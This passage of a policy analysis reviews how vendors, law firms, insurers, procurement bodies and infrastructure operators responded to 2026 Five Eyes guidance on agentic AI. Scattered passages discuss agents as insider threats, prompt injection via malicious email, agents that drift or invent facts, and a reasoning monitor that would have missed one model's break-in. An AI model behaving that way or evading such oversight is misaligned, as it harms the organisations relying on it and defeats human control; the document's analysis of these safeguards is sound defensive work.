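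A second Zscaler post, on 30 June, covered the agency heads' statement urging organisations to use AI in their defences. Dobell and Gillis (2026), in *Five Eyes Cyber Agencies Signal a New AI Security Consensus*, warned that organisations without AI-enabled security risk giving attackers an advantage. They recommended Zscaler's products under each of the statement's five actions, but did not mention the official limit on agents from May.

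Smaller vendors quoted in the press mostly agreed with the agencies. CSO Online's *Security agencies draw red lines around agentic AI deployments* (2026) quoted Piyush Sharma, chief executive of the security company Tuskira, as saying that organisations can't put agents into production "and hope the guardrails hold". Nick Tausek of Swimlane, a security automation company, wanted human approval built into "high-risk workflows" and automatic containment when an agent misbehaves. His advice assumes that agents will do high-risk work. CSO Online also reported that human oversight should ensure agents "are approved for non-sensitive, low-risk tasks", whereas in the guidance, oversight is meant to stop agents approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones by themselves.

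The table sets out how five vendors handled the limit and what they had to sell.

| Vendor | Treatment of the low-risk limit | Main remedy | What it was selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | Left out | Verified identity for each agent | An identity product, with a demo |
| Radiant Logic | Described as a first step | A registry of authorised agents | Software for unifying identity data |
| Graham, for Okta | Left out | Governance of all identities | Identity management and a "blueprint" for agents |
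| Xage | Left out, but kept the warning on broad access | Control over each action | Access control and agent monitoring |
| Zscaler | Described as a first step | Segmentation, logs and human approval | Network and cloud security |

### The companies that make agents

The companies that build agents and agent platforms published a good deal about security in 2026, but little of it seems to respond to the guidance. Google, Salesforce and ServiceNow seem to have issued no prominent response. Microsoft released Agent 365, its product for managing agents, for general sale on 1 May, the day the guidance came out. Such a launch takes months to prepare, so the timing is almost certainly a coincidence, but it shows that some of the recommended controls were coming to market without any push from the agencies. Microsoft (2026) announced rules to limit what agents may do and a June preview of a feature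 that blocks running coding agents if they behave maliciously.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* offers a more precise way to judge risk than the agencies do. It defines an agent's "reachable surface" as the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent, and its "effective blast radius" as the harm still possible with security controls in place. A further measure is the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

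For example, an invoice agent might be able to prepare any payment but need a person to release it. Its reachable surface includes the whole payment system, but the worst it can do alone is prepare a bad payment. If the agent may release payments under $500 by itself, the worst outcome depends on how many it can release before somebody checks, and 200 of them could total almost $100,000. The agencies' three factors (impact, likelihood and reversibility) show that total less clearly, because organisations apply them to one action at a time.

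The agencies did not say whether to measure an agent's blast radius before or after adding controls, and OpenAI measures it after. This removes most of what a strict reading of the advice would require and suits a company that sells agents, but engineers also usually assess risk this way.

Anthropic had its own framework, *Zero Trust for AI Agents*. According to Dobell and Gillis, the agencies' June recommendations closely matched its lessons. This is a vendor's comparison with the June statement, so it doesn't show Anthropic's view of the May limit.

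### Nadella's insider argument

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the most prominent argument from an agent maker on 10 October, in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argued that engineers can trace what a conventional program does to particular code, but they can't trace a model's output to particular training data or settings. Companies nonetheless give models access to their most sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions". Nadella wrote that a model provider's assurances do not relieve the companies using the model of responsibility for those actions.

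Nadella proposed treating models as companies treat powerful employees. Any capable insider can make mistakes or be compromised, so companies give insiders an identity, limit their privileges, log their activity and contain the damage they can do. He wanted models to show their reasoning in writing, but he did not consider this dependable because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in supports his doubt.

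He also warned that having models check each other can leave a company with one opaque model watching another. He wrote that the controls on what a model may access and do "must sit outside the model", and traced this idea to a security principle from the 1970s. His position is close to that of the agencies, which recommend a second agent to check tasks but also want constraints that agents cannot override. In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) counted seven rules in Nadella's proposal, including the brake, and highlighted the phrase "Trust the model the least".

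Nadella based this case on established company practice and did not mention the guidance. The idea was already in circulation, as the agencies had warned in May that an attacker could exploit a compromised agent "as an insider threat". On 9 June, *Beyond Human Oversight* (Quinn, 2026), from the large security company Palo Alto Networks, described agents as "the new corporate 'insiders'", also without naming the guidance. Nadella's essay is therefore poor evidence that the agencies influenced Microsoft, though it shows that their views on safeguards had become fairly ordinary in the industry.

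Nadella and the agencies disagree about which tasks to give AI. He assumed that models handle sensitive data and critical work, and asked how to contain them. He did not suggest taking that work away from them. This is a reasonable position for companies that already use models this way, but Microsoft profits from it by selling both the agents and the software to manage them.

The comparison with employees also has a weakness. An employee may hesitate over an odd request for fear of being dismissed or prosecuted, but a model has no such reason to hesitate. Companies would therefore need tighter controls for agents than for staff with similar access. The agencies' warning about rules designed for people applies here.

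Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, at an event run by Commonwealth Bank. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, endorsed it and added that "none of this argues for slowing adoption". He wrote that companies should adopt agents the way a bank hires staff, by establishing identity, limiting authority and logging everything. He also suggested listing every agent on the register that records which employees may sign for what, which is useful and takes little effort. But a bank that hires carefully also asks whether it needs the post at all, and the agencies told organisations to ask much the same about their repetitive work.

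### Forrester and AEGIS

The research company Forrester gave the guidance one of its warmest receptions. In *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, it praised the "thoughtful, pragmatic approach" and contrasted it with Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things. It then presented its own framework, AEGIS, as the way to comply. AEGIS has 39 controls in six domains, and Forrester wrote that the guidance maps to those domains "almost point for point". It gave three examples, some of which support the claim better than others.

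AEGIS and the agencies' advice match most closely on human approval. AEGIS requires it for actions with irreversible effects. The agencies want it for actions that are hard to reverse, and also for high-impact actions, such as a system reset, even if somebody could undo them later. Forrester described its requirements as "formal controls, not recommendations", but the difference is small for a customer because both AEGIS and the agencies' advice are voluntary.

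AEGIS partly matches the agencies' advice on agent behaviour. It supplies categories for describing an agent's intent and for evaluating its behaviour before and during deployment. The agencies similarly recommend comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline and flagging differences between its stated intentions and its actions. Good categories would help a company write the baseline, but they would not detect an agent that misdescribes what it is doing. The agencies also call for adversarial testing and hard limits on actions.

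Forrester's third example is a governance board with members from security, IT, legal, privacy, compliance and business leadership. The agencies ask organisations to maintain governance policies, define legal accountability and assign ownership of risks, but they never mention a board. A board may be a good way to do those things in a large company, but a firm with 30 employees could satisfy the guidance by naming one responsible manager.

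Forrester's comparison doesn't mention the low-risk limit or the suggestion to reduce or eliminate low-value processes. It describes the guidance as aimed at "high-impact systems" that support governments and critical infrastructure. Those organisations are part of the intended audience, but the agencies advise them to use agents only for low-risk tasks. A company could adopt the approval gates, intent categories and board that Forrester describes and believe it had followed the agencies' advice, even if it put an agent in charge of payroll.

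Forrester also noted that the agencies consider methods for evaluating agents immature, and wrote that the AEGIS framework "fills that gap" because its controls map to other frameworks, including the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This claim is weaker still, because mapping controls to other frameworks doesn't improve the tests, which can't yet reliably establish whether an agent is secure. The agencies also say that ATLAS focuses on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

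A security team with no plan for agents could still benefit from working through the 39 controls in AEGIS, which does overlap with the guidance on oversight. Forrester's post is less reliable as a summary of what the agencies advised, and it ends by inviting the firm's clients to book a session on AEGIS.

In May, Forrester also predicted that public and private organisations would adopt the guidance as they had the Essential Eight, Australia's list of basic measures against cyber attacks. In July, Graham reported that the Australian Signals Directorate planned to move beyond the Essential Eight to a broader series that might cover agentic AI, which would make Forrester's comparison more apt.

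### Industry associations

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, called the guidance a baseline in its research notes. At least some of those notes carry a disclosure that AI helped produce them and that they had no official review, so they are weak evidence of the association's settled view. The term "baseline" fits the safeguards, which are a minimum that companies can add to, but not the limit on tasks, which is a maximum that companies can't exceed while following the advice.

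ASIS International, an association for security professionals, covered the guidance in its magazine without disputing any of it. *Security Agencies Issue Guidance on Safely Implementing Agentic AI Capabilities* quotes the guidance's conclusion at length, including the advice to begin with "clearly defined low-risk tasks", but omits the "only" sentence from its introduction. The article therefore gave members an accurate account of the staged reading without mentioning the strict one.

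### Too restrictive, too late or too general

Open criticism of the guidance was rare, and most of it came from companies that otherwise praised it. Zscaler made the best case that caution can go too far. It argued that best practices come from implementation and not from "the vacuum of theory", so nobody will have mature ones until organisations have used agents in earnest. This is a problem for the strict reading of the guidance, because if everybody keeps to harmless tasks until the standards mature, there may be too little experience to develop them.

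The agencies have a good answer. Organisations can gain much of that experience without putting anything valuable at risk, by running agents on low-risk work and attacking them in closed test environments. The British centre, in the post that New Business carried, expected agents to bring "significant benefits in many scenarios" and advised organisations to start small. Tests will miss some things that only live use reveals, but a company learns more about fraud by attacking its invoice agent in a test than by letting it pay real suppliers for a year. Zscaler also said that "doing nothing is not a viable alternative", but the agencies suggested scrapping useless processes and never recommended doing nothing.

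The complaint that the advice came too late is harder to answer, because the agencies themselves said agents were already in use in critical infrastructure. Token Security wrote that organisations had applied controls designed for chatbots to agents, and that most would not notice the gap until it was too late. A phased introduction is little help to a company that gave its agent broad access last year. The best reply is that most of the safeguards also work after deployment. A company can narrow permissions and replace shared keys on a running agent, and the agencies recommend taking back autonomy after failures.

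Quinn made a related criticism of regulators' guidance in general. She argued that human supervision is necessary for accountability but too slow on its own. Palo Alto Networks' researchers reported that attackers had taken data within an hour in about 20% of recent breaches. In one month of testing with advanced models, the company disclosed 26 catalogued vulnerabilities covering 75 separate issues, compared with fewer than five in a typical month. Her figures strongly support faster defence, but they don't show that it requires an agent with wide authority, since a fixed rule can also disconnect an infected laptop in seconds. The agencies had conceded that agents "can outpace human monitoring capability", and they recommend automatic restrictions as well as human review.

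Forrester's remark that "general guidance has inherent limits" is the mildest of the criticisms and probably the most accurate. The agencies were writing for developers, vendors and operators in five countries, so they could hardly set one payment limit or error rate for all of them. They did ask each organisation to adapt the advice to its own risk tolerance, and they were quite specific in places, even naming the protocol agents should use to authenticate each other. But they could have defined "low-risk" or given a worked example of an agent that had earned more authority. The vendors who offered to fill in the details concentrated on identities, permissions and logs, and left customers to decide which tasks an agent should have.

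## How lawyers, public buyers and insurers read the guidance

Law firms began summarising the guidance for clients within a week of its publication. Like the security vendors' responses, these client alerts were partly advertising, but the lawyers focused more on what might happen to a company that ignored the non-binding guidance. They mostly expected it to gain some legal weight but were less clear about how.

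### The law firms' readings

Crowell & Moring gave its clients the staged reading in an alert of 19 May, which describes advice to adopt agents incrementally, "beginning with low-risk tasks", and leaves out the "only" sentence. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), published on 10 June, gives the same reading. It quotes the agencies' warning against "broad or unrestricted access" but omits the next sentence, which contains the limit.

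Lawyers at a third firm, Polsinelli, picked a different sentence from the same paragraph. Their National Law Review article, *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), gave the agencies' "bottom line" as advice to fit agent risks into an organisation's existing security model. It did not mention low-risk tasks.

Two Sydney lawyers were the exception. In A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), they reported the "only" sentence almost word for word. They also described a progressive approach in which autonomy expands "only as security controls mature", without explaining how the two fit together. The quoted wording is partly the firm's own, since the agencies wrote about the maturity of the whole field. A client could easily take it to mean their own company's controls, which is a much easier condition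 to meet.

A&O Shearman reported the strict wording, but none of the four firms adopted the strict reading as its own advice. A lawyer's client still has more reason than most readers to know about the "only" sentence, because an opponent in a lawsuit would quote it.

Mayer Brown gave companies the most discretion. It suggested that they consider the recommendations "in the context of other business priorities, the pace of innovation", changing security requirements and their own tolerance for risk. This is fair advice for a voluntary document, and the agencies also ask organisations to consider their own risk posture. But the agencies put containment ahead of efficiency, and the pace of innovation is a poor reason to depart from that, because competitors' use of agents does not make a company's own agent less likely to follow instructions in a malicious email.

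The legal technology site LLRX was more cautious about lawyers' own use of agents. Its *Prompt Injection* (2026) asks whether it is wise to trust a law practice to software whose vendors warn that attacks remain possible. It recommends the guidance's conclusion, which contains the staged wording, as "a clear overview of the right approach". A law firm would find the strict wording very restrictive, since nearly everything in a client's file is confidential.

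### Evidence of reasonable care

The guidance could gain legal weight through a lawsuit. Suppose an AI support agent sends customers' bank details to a stranger, and a customer who loses money sues the company for negligence. The customer has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. The guidance bears mainly on the second point, because it shows that the risk and precautions against it were publicly known by 1 May 2026. A court could consider it alongside expert testimony and ordinary industry practice without treating it as law.

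Polsinelli's lawyers advised companies to treat guidance of this kind as industry standards that "could establish duties of care and legal obligations". The Five Eyes guidance seems more likely to help a court decide what an existing duty requires than to create a new one.

Some recommendations would carry more weight than others. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the loss L:

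B < P × L

If the earlier invoice agent, which saves $200,000 a year and could lose $5 million to fraud, has a 1% chance of fraud each year, the expected annual loss is $50,000. If narrowing the agent's credentials costs $3,000 and prevents most of that loss, a company that doesn't narrow them looks careless. Giving up the agent would cost $200,000 a year, more than the expected loss, so the test would not require it. On these numbers, a court would have good reason to expect the safeguards and little reason to enforce the low-risk limit. But the agencies don't estimate the probability of fraud, so each side would have to hire an expert to do it.

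The wording would help both sides in a lawsuit. A claimant could quote the "only" sentence and the passage in which the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors call human oversight and rigorous monitoring "not optional safeguards but essential prerequisites". The company could cite the advice on phased deployment and the agencies' statement that the guidance is not legal advice. That disclaimer may protect the agencies, but it wouldn't stop a claimant from using the document as evidence.

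Crowell & Moring advised companies to prepare for such disputes by using two published catalogues of threats, OWASP's list for agents and MITRE ATLAS, before putting an agent into use. This would help create "a defensible record" that the company had considered and addressed the risks. For the support agent, the record might show that the company identified the risk of prompt injection in March, removed the agent's access to bank details in April and tested the change before launch.

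The dates matter because a record written after the leak would persuade nobody. A record can also hurt the company. If it shows that an engineer warned about the bank details and a manager left them in place to save a week, it becomes the claimant's best evidence. Crowell's advice is therefore sound if a company intends to act on what it finds, but risky if it mainly wants the paperwork.

A court could plausibly cite the guidance, and doing so would be legally ordinary, but none of the four firms named a court that had. All four wrote within six weeks of its publication, when hardly any lawsuit about a later incident could have reached judgment.

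### Contract terms

A contract can turn advice into an obligation much faster. If a hospital's contract requires its supplier to give every agent its own identity, the supplier breaches it by letting five agents share one key, even if a court would not call that negligent. Mayer Brown suggested that companies consider the guidance in "managing risks through contract".

A contract that only requires a supplier to "comply with the guidance" would work badly. Mayer Brown counted more than 100 recommendations, which address developers, vendors and operators in different places. Many leave room for judgement, and the guidance doesn't define "low-risk", so the parties could argue about whether sorting a patient's messages qualifies. A buyer would do better to copy a few recommendations that somebody can check, such as separate keys, credentials that expire and logs that the agent can't alter.

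Contracts need a separate term for model changes, because an update can invalidate months of testing. In a November blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) proposed that private buyers borrow from a new US government clause that combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. Notice alone does little for a buyer who can't try the new model before the old one is withdrawn.

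A June draft of the government clause required at least 30 days' notice of planned changes. That is about 22 working days, in which an invoice agent handling 40 payments a day would process 880. If all 880 were free of errors, the company could rule out only error rates above about one in 290, by the earlier rule of thumb. A company that wanted to repeat the earlier 75-day trial would need longer notice or a way to replay old invoices through the new model.

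Contracts between private companies are rarely public, so suppliers may have accepted terms based on the guidance without outsiders knowing. Neither Mayer Brown nor Zava cited a contract that names the guidance.

### Regulators

Regulators that already have a general power to act against unreasonably weak security can use the guidance without making a new rule. They can investigate an incident, compare the company's precautions with published advice and require particular fixes in an order or settlement. The order or settlement binds only that company, but others will read it as a sign of what the regulator expects.

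Polsinelli's National Law Review article cites past US enforcement, including a 2024 order, as highlighting the need for risk assessments, vendor oversight and active monitoring. It mentions the order in discussing the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The guidance asks for similar measures, but the order predates it, so the order shows how such enforcement works, not that a regulator will use this guidance in the same way. The lawyers also noted the White House's preference for implementing existing approaches, which makes such enforcement more likely than a new American rule for agents.

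Crowell & Moring also wrote that the EU AI Act already classifies certain systems, "including high-autonomy agents", as high-risk. This is too broad, because the Act sorts systems mainly by their use. An agent that screens job applicants can count as high-risk, while an equally autonomous one that books meeting rooms normally would not. The Act's categories, like the agencies' advice, depend on the task, but the Act imposes legal duties on risky uses instead of advising against them.

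Neither firm identified a regulator that had relied on the guidance. Banking, energy and other sector regulators often have more direct powers than a general consumer regulator.

### Public procurement

By October, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, had written AI requirements into a clause for its own contracts. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), opens by saying that contracting officers "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI capabilities. This is the main difference from the agencies' guidance, which uses "should".

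In May, Crowell & Moring pointed out that the proposed clause would require a contractor, after a security incident involving government data, to preserve all relevant logs, forensic images and other evidence for at least 90 days. The firm thought the agencies' advice on logs could help contractors comply. The agencies recommend comprehensive logs but give no retention period.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft kept the 90-day rule and the duty to report incidents to CISA and the contracting officer within 72 hours and send daily updates. It also kept the requirement that a model's path from input to output be auditable, including in agentic processes.

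The final clause followed in late September and took effect on 19 October. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from the standard purchasing rules for a whole category of contracts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule. In an April memo on its deviations, GSA (2026) required its purchasing staff to follow the deviation text instead of the codified rule. So the clause already binds contractors whose contracts include it, even though rulemaking is still to come.

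The 90-day rule probably survived. The changes that Will reported do not include its removal, but Will does not confirm that it stayed either.

Even if it did, the rule wouldn't preserve logs that the contractor had already deleted, because the 90 days run from the incident. In the Binance theft, the attackers first got in during June and took the money at the end of October. A contractor that normally deletes logs after 30 days could have kept everything it still had and learned nothing about the first break-in. For that kind of attack, the ordinary retention period matters more than the 90 days.

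According to Wiley's October alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final clause covers purchases of agentic systems, chatbots and similar products when the system handles government data and its language-model functions are a material feature. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses language models only in its own internal systems. A contractor's payroll agent would therefore normally fall outside the clause, although the agencies' advice applies to it.

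Unlike the guidance, the clause is enforceable within its scope. Will reported that the government may suspend use of a model at any time, and that contractors have seven days to disclose a material change that weakens safety guardrails. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value.

But the clause is not evidence that the guidance changed procurement. GSA published its first draft in March, eight weeks before the guidance, and Pullin and colleagues list the incident rules among those that did not change after that. Neither they nor Will mentions the guidance. Much of the clause deals with other matters, such as who owns government data, foreign control of models and the factual accuracy of answers. Neither account describes a limit on how risky a task an agency may give an agent.

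The guidance is more likely to influence the Defense Department directly. Crowell & Moring reported in May that the department had signalled plans to set mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress wanted these drawn from existing reference documents to the "maximum extent feasible". The firm reasoned that the guidance might inform the requirements because it was among the first documents on agent security with US government backing.

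Before putting the guidance into contracts, the department would have to choose it over other references and rewrite its recommendations as requirements that an assessor can test. Standards that already consist of numbered controls would be easier to use. The department would probably adopt the safeguards but not the limit to low-risk tasks, since a military buyer can hardly confine agents to non-sensitive work. As of Crowell's alert on 19 May, the requirements were still a plan, so they show only that the department could adopt the guidance.

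### Directors' duties in Australia

Australian lawyers have written the most about company directors' personal responsibility for AI agents. Almost all of this writing is about agents in general, and one of the main pieces came out a month before the guidance.

In *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026) wrote that organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even without explicit human instruction. Directors' existing duties to act with care and diligence and in the company's best interests apply to how they govern agents.

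Mallesons' *Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* explains why a company may find it hard to avoid responsibility for an agent's mistake. An employer can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the scope of their authority. An AI agent is not a separate legal entity, and Australian law is likely to treat it as part of the company's IT systems, so the company may not be able to make that argument about an agent. Mallesons added that directors may face personal liability for how they manage these risks.

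This complicates the comparison between agents and employees that Nadella and others made. The comparison is useful for deciding what an agent may access, but for liability, the company should assume that any payment the agent makes counts as the company's own.

Mallesons contributed the legal part of a white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia. According to IDM's *Directors Cannot Rely On Automation as a Legal Defence*, the institute advises boards to treat deploying an agent as delegating authority, not buying technology. It wants every agent to have an owner, defined limits on its authority, and decisions that the company can audit and explain. Daniel Popovski, a policy adviser at the institute, wrote that checking whether an output is correct is no longer enough, and that organisations must also ask, "was the decision authorised?" For example, a payment can go to the right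 supplier for the right amount without having been authorised.

The MinterEllison guide is more practical than the agencies' guidance on which tasks to allow. Evans and colleagues recommend "bright lines", limits on what agents must never do independently. Their examples include decisions with significant legal consequences, actions affecting vulnerable people, and irreversible or high-value transactions above a set threshold. A board that sets the threshold at $1,000, for example, gives staff a rule they can apply, whereas the agencies leave "low-risk" undefined.

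They also suggest classifying each agent by its function, predictability, operating environment, access and autonomy, and reclassifying it when any of these changes materially. For example, an agent that started by sorting invoices would be reclassified if it gained access to the bank account six months later. Bright lines fit the staged reading well. They are more permissive than the strict reading, because an agent may still work on sensitive matters if a person makes the final decision.

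Evans and colleagues want someone without specialised technical knowledge to be able to stop an agent immediately, and want companies to test this as they test other emergency plans. But unlike the agencies, they also consider moving too slowly a competitive risk.

None of these documents makes the guidance a legal standard for directors. Mallesons comes closest, advising organisations to engage with the "evolving guidance" from governments and institutions. It is reasonable to infer that a director who ignored published advice from Australia's cyber security agency would struggle to show diligence. A director who read it, asked management about the company's agents and recorded reasons for accepting some risk would be in a much better position. Australian company law gives some protection to informed business judgements made in good faith.

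The agencies ask organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies. This helps staff know who must act, but a policy can't transfer the company's liability to the manager it names. Both IDM and Mallesons note that liability for agents' actions is still untested in Australia, so the lawyers base their confident statements about responsibility on existing principles, not on decided cases about agents.

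### Insurers

Insurers could push companies to follow the guidance even if no court or regulator requires it. A cyber insurer might ask on its application form whether agents can release payments, charge more if they can, or make cover conditional on a human approving those payments. A company that had ignored the guidance might then follow it to keep its policy.

The insurance trade press saw this possibility early. Libatique, in *Five Eyes warning*, quoted the strict limit word for word and wrote that the guidance points to a growing role for agent governance in cyber underwriting, particularly how firms design privileges, monitor agents and manage outside tools. The agencies do not discuss underwriting, so this is the reporter's inference, though a sensible one. The article quotes no insurer and gives no example of a changed premium, exclusion or application form. It is evidence that the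 subject reached insurers, but offers little information about how they responded.

The guidance would help an underwriter more with choosing questions than with setting prices. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how often agents cause losses, which it can't do from the agencies' scenarios. An underwriter can still ask whether each agent has its own credentials, and treat a company that doesn't know as a worse risk.

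Libatique mentions that insurers could also use agents themselves, in underwriting, claims and customer service. A claims agent would often need medical or financial records, so the strict reading would rule it out. Under the staged reading, an insurer could begin with an agent that checks whether a form is complete and leave payment decisions to staff.

### China's agent policy

China published a policy on agents one week after the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance. According to Crowell & Moring, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the policy together on 8 May, setting out standard safety principles while promoting rapid adoption. The policy supports the "AI Plus" initiative, which aims for 90% AI integration in key industries by 2030. That target covers AI generally, not just agents.

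The Five Eyes agencies set no such target in their guidance, and they ask organisations to consider whether a repetitive process needs to exist at all. The documents differ partly because all six Five Eyes agencies are security bodies, while two of the three Chinese agencies are responsible for the economy or industry. Western governments promote AI too, but in separate documents, so an Australian manufacturer has to reconcile safety and the drive to adopt on its own, while a Chinese one reads about both in the same policy.

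## How critical-infrastructure operators responded

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors wrote the guidance partly for operators of critical infrastructure. Under the low-risk limit, a power company can let an agent book meeting rooms, but its core work is usually sensitive, dangerous if it goes wrong, or both. Read strictly, the limit therefore rules out more uses of agents for these operators than for most organisations.

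Their mistakes also affect people who never chose to use an agent. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) compares a failed AI model at a bank, which might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, with a failed AI control system at a utility, which could cut off power or water. The bank example is mild, given what the Binance thieves took, but Binance could freeze part of the stolen money, while a dialysis clinic can't recover the hours it spent without water.

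### What sector bodies told their members

Hardly any operators in energy, water, health and finance seem to have responded publicly to the guidance. A utility has little reason to publish its opinion of voluntary advice, and some reason not to reveal where it uses agents, so this silence isn't evidence of agreement or dissent.

The sector bodies mostly passed the guidance on. The American Hospital Association (2026) summarised the topics it covered on 1 May and gave contact details for two advisers, without taking a view. Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Agencies Warn of Agentic AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) quoted that summary to rural providers five days later. ICBA's *CISA issues agentic AI guidance* (2026) gave community banks a short version of CISA's announcement.

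WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing centre, added its own advice. In *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, Snow (2026) recommended least privilege, separated networks and continuous monitoring, so that agents "enhance efficiency without introducing unintended security gaps". The notice left out the agencies' advice to limit agents to low-risk work, as did CISA's own bulletin and the manufacturing trade press article *CISA, Partners Offer Agentic AI Adoption Guidance*.

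Sector bodies said more about AI in other settings. FS-ISAC, the banks' information-sharing centre, had already issued *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) on 19 April, but that advisory concerns attackers who use AI to find software flaws. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute and ABA Recommend AI Agent Security Guides*, two American banking associations asked NIST for voluntary guides, scaled to risk, to help banks establish which automated system is acting and what it may do. This request overlaps with the agencies' advice on identity, although the banks' aim was to speed up adoption safely.

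In health care, Periop Leader (2026) reported in June that John Riggi of the American Hospital Association had endorsed a separate guide to AI security that covers agents, calling it a "must-read". The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a framework for clinical agents in October. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that it covers what an agent may do and who is responsible for it, and requires evidence that the agent performs well. The framework is for clinical work, which the strict reading rules out because it is sensitive and not low-risk. It is much closer to the staged reading, with evidence as the condition for giving an agent more authority.

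### What security firms and consultants advised

Other firms, usually with something to sell, addressed operators more directly. *The Agentic AI Blindspot* (Dagenhart and Randall, 2026) told health systems that every recommendation in the guidance starts from caution. Schneider Downs, an accounting firm, told banks in *Governing Agentic AI* that the time to get governance right was "now". These are the firms' opinions and don't show what hospitals and banks think.

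The professional association ISACA cited the guidance and gave the clearest staged advice for industrial sites. *Scaling AI Responsibly Across Industrial Operations* recommends starting with agents that only advise, checking their advice against what happened, and then widening their authority while keeping a tested way to return to manual control. This is more useful than the agencies' general advice on phased deployment because an engineer can compare a month of recommendations with the plant's records before letting the agent control any equipment.

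Andy Bochman, a consultant to water utilities, took a much more restrictive view shortly before the guidance came out. After a security conference in April, he concluded in *AI Guardrails #4* (Bochman, 2026) that only the best-resourced utilities should consider experimenting with agents in or near operations, and that the other 99% should wait and watch. The United States has about 500 large water and wastewater utilities and some 50,000 smaller ones.

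Bochman worried most about failures that involve no attacker. An authorised agent can drift, invent facts or pursue the wrong target, and security software won't necessarily flag this as abnormal. He wrote that the conference speakers didn't discuss such failures, and the host agreed that detecting them isn't part of a security specialist's job. A small utility may have nobody else to detect them, which is a good reason for it to wait. Bochman was more open to agents as security assistants. Many small utilities have no security operations centre, and he thought even imperfect AI analysis might improve on what they have.

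In *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, chief executive of the OT security company Dragos, argued that boards and investors were pushing companies to adopt products they would have tested more patiently if they weren't called "AI". He did not advise operators to avoid AI, but he wanted them to plan for a supplier going bankrupt overnight and for failures that nobody can explain because the plant has become too complex. In September, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he argued that industrial companies were adopting AI faster than they were extending security monitoring to their operational networks. Dragos sells that monitoring, but his point about finding causes holds regardless, because an operator with no record of what happened on the plant network can't tell whether an agent, an attacker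 or a worn valve caused a shutdown.

### Advising an operator and controlling equipment

An advisory agent reads data and suggests an action to a person, while a controlling agent can send the command itself. Suppose an agent in a grid control room detects an overloaded power line. An advisory agent would recommend opening a breaker, the switch that disconnects the line, and an operator would check other instruments before deciding. A controlling agent would open the breaker itself, and if it had misread the data, the operator might learn of the mistake only from its effects.

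Closing the breaker again doesn't undo those effects. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and disconnect in turn. A pump moving 200 litres a second into a full tank spills 120,000 litres in ten minutes, and switching it off doesn't recover the water. Operators can't restore a physical process from a backup the way an office can restore a deleted file.

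In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (2026), the blogger Tom Alrich applied this difference to the NERC CIP standards, the cybersecurity rules for North America's high-voltage grid. He argued that the standards don't cover an agent that advises an authorised person, because it has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. He thought an agent should never control the grid, because nobody can audit a language model beforehand or be sure they have fixed a fault in it.

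Alrich wanted complete certainty that an agent would never act on a false emergency. No human operator can offer that either, so the fairer test is whether the agent makes fewer or less serious mistakes. His stronger argument is that an engineer can correct a bug in a conventional program and test the correction, whereas a model's supplier can block one bad action but a similar fault may return in another form.

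The 15-minute argument works better for planning than for emergencies. An operator with two minutes to prevent a blackout may follow a recommendation without checking it, so that the agent affects the grid almost immediately. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even without the pressure of an impending blackout.

An advisory arrangement can also weaken without anyone changing the agent's permissions. ISACA warns that relying on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when a plant's systems fail. Pendleton and colleagues similarly expect AI to displace workers and leave fewer chances to intervene or reverse course. A company that counts manual control as a safeguard therefore needs to keep enough people in practice.

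### What operators' agents do

One of the best-documented deployments is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which oversees grid reliability in much of the western United States. Its agents help staff review requests to take power plants and transmission lines out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that CAISO handles more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and that reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, so this is a vendor's account, though it draws on a CAISO employee's presentation.

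At CAISO, one agent analyses the next day's outages overnight and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. Some agents start when an event triggers them, without waiting for a request. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

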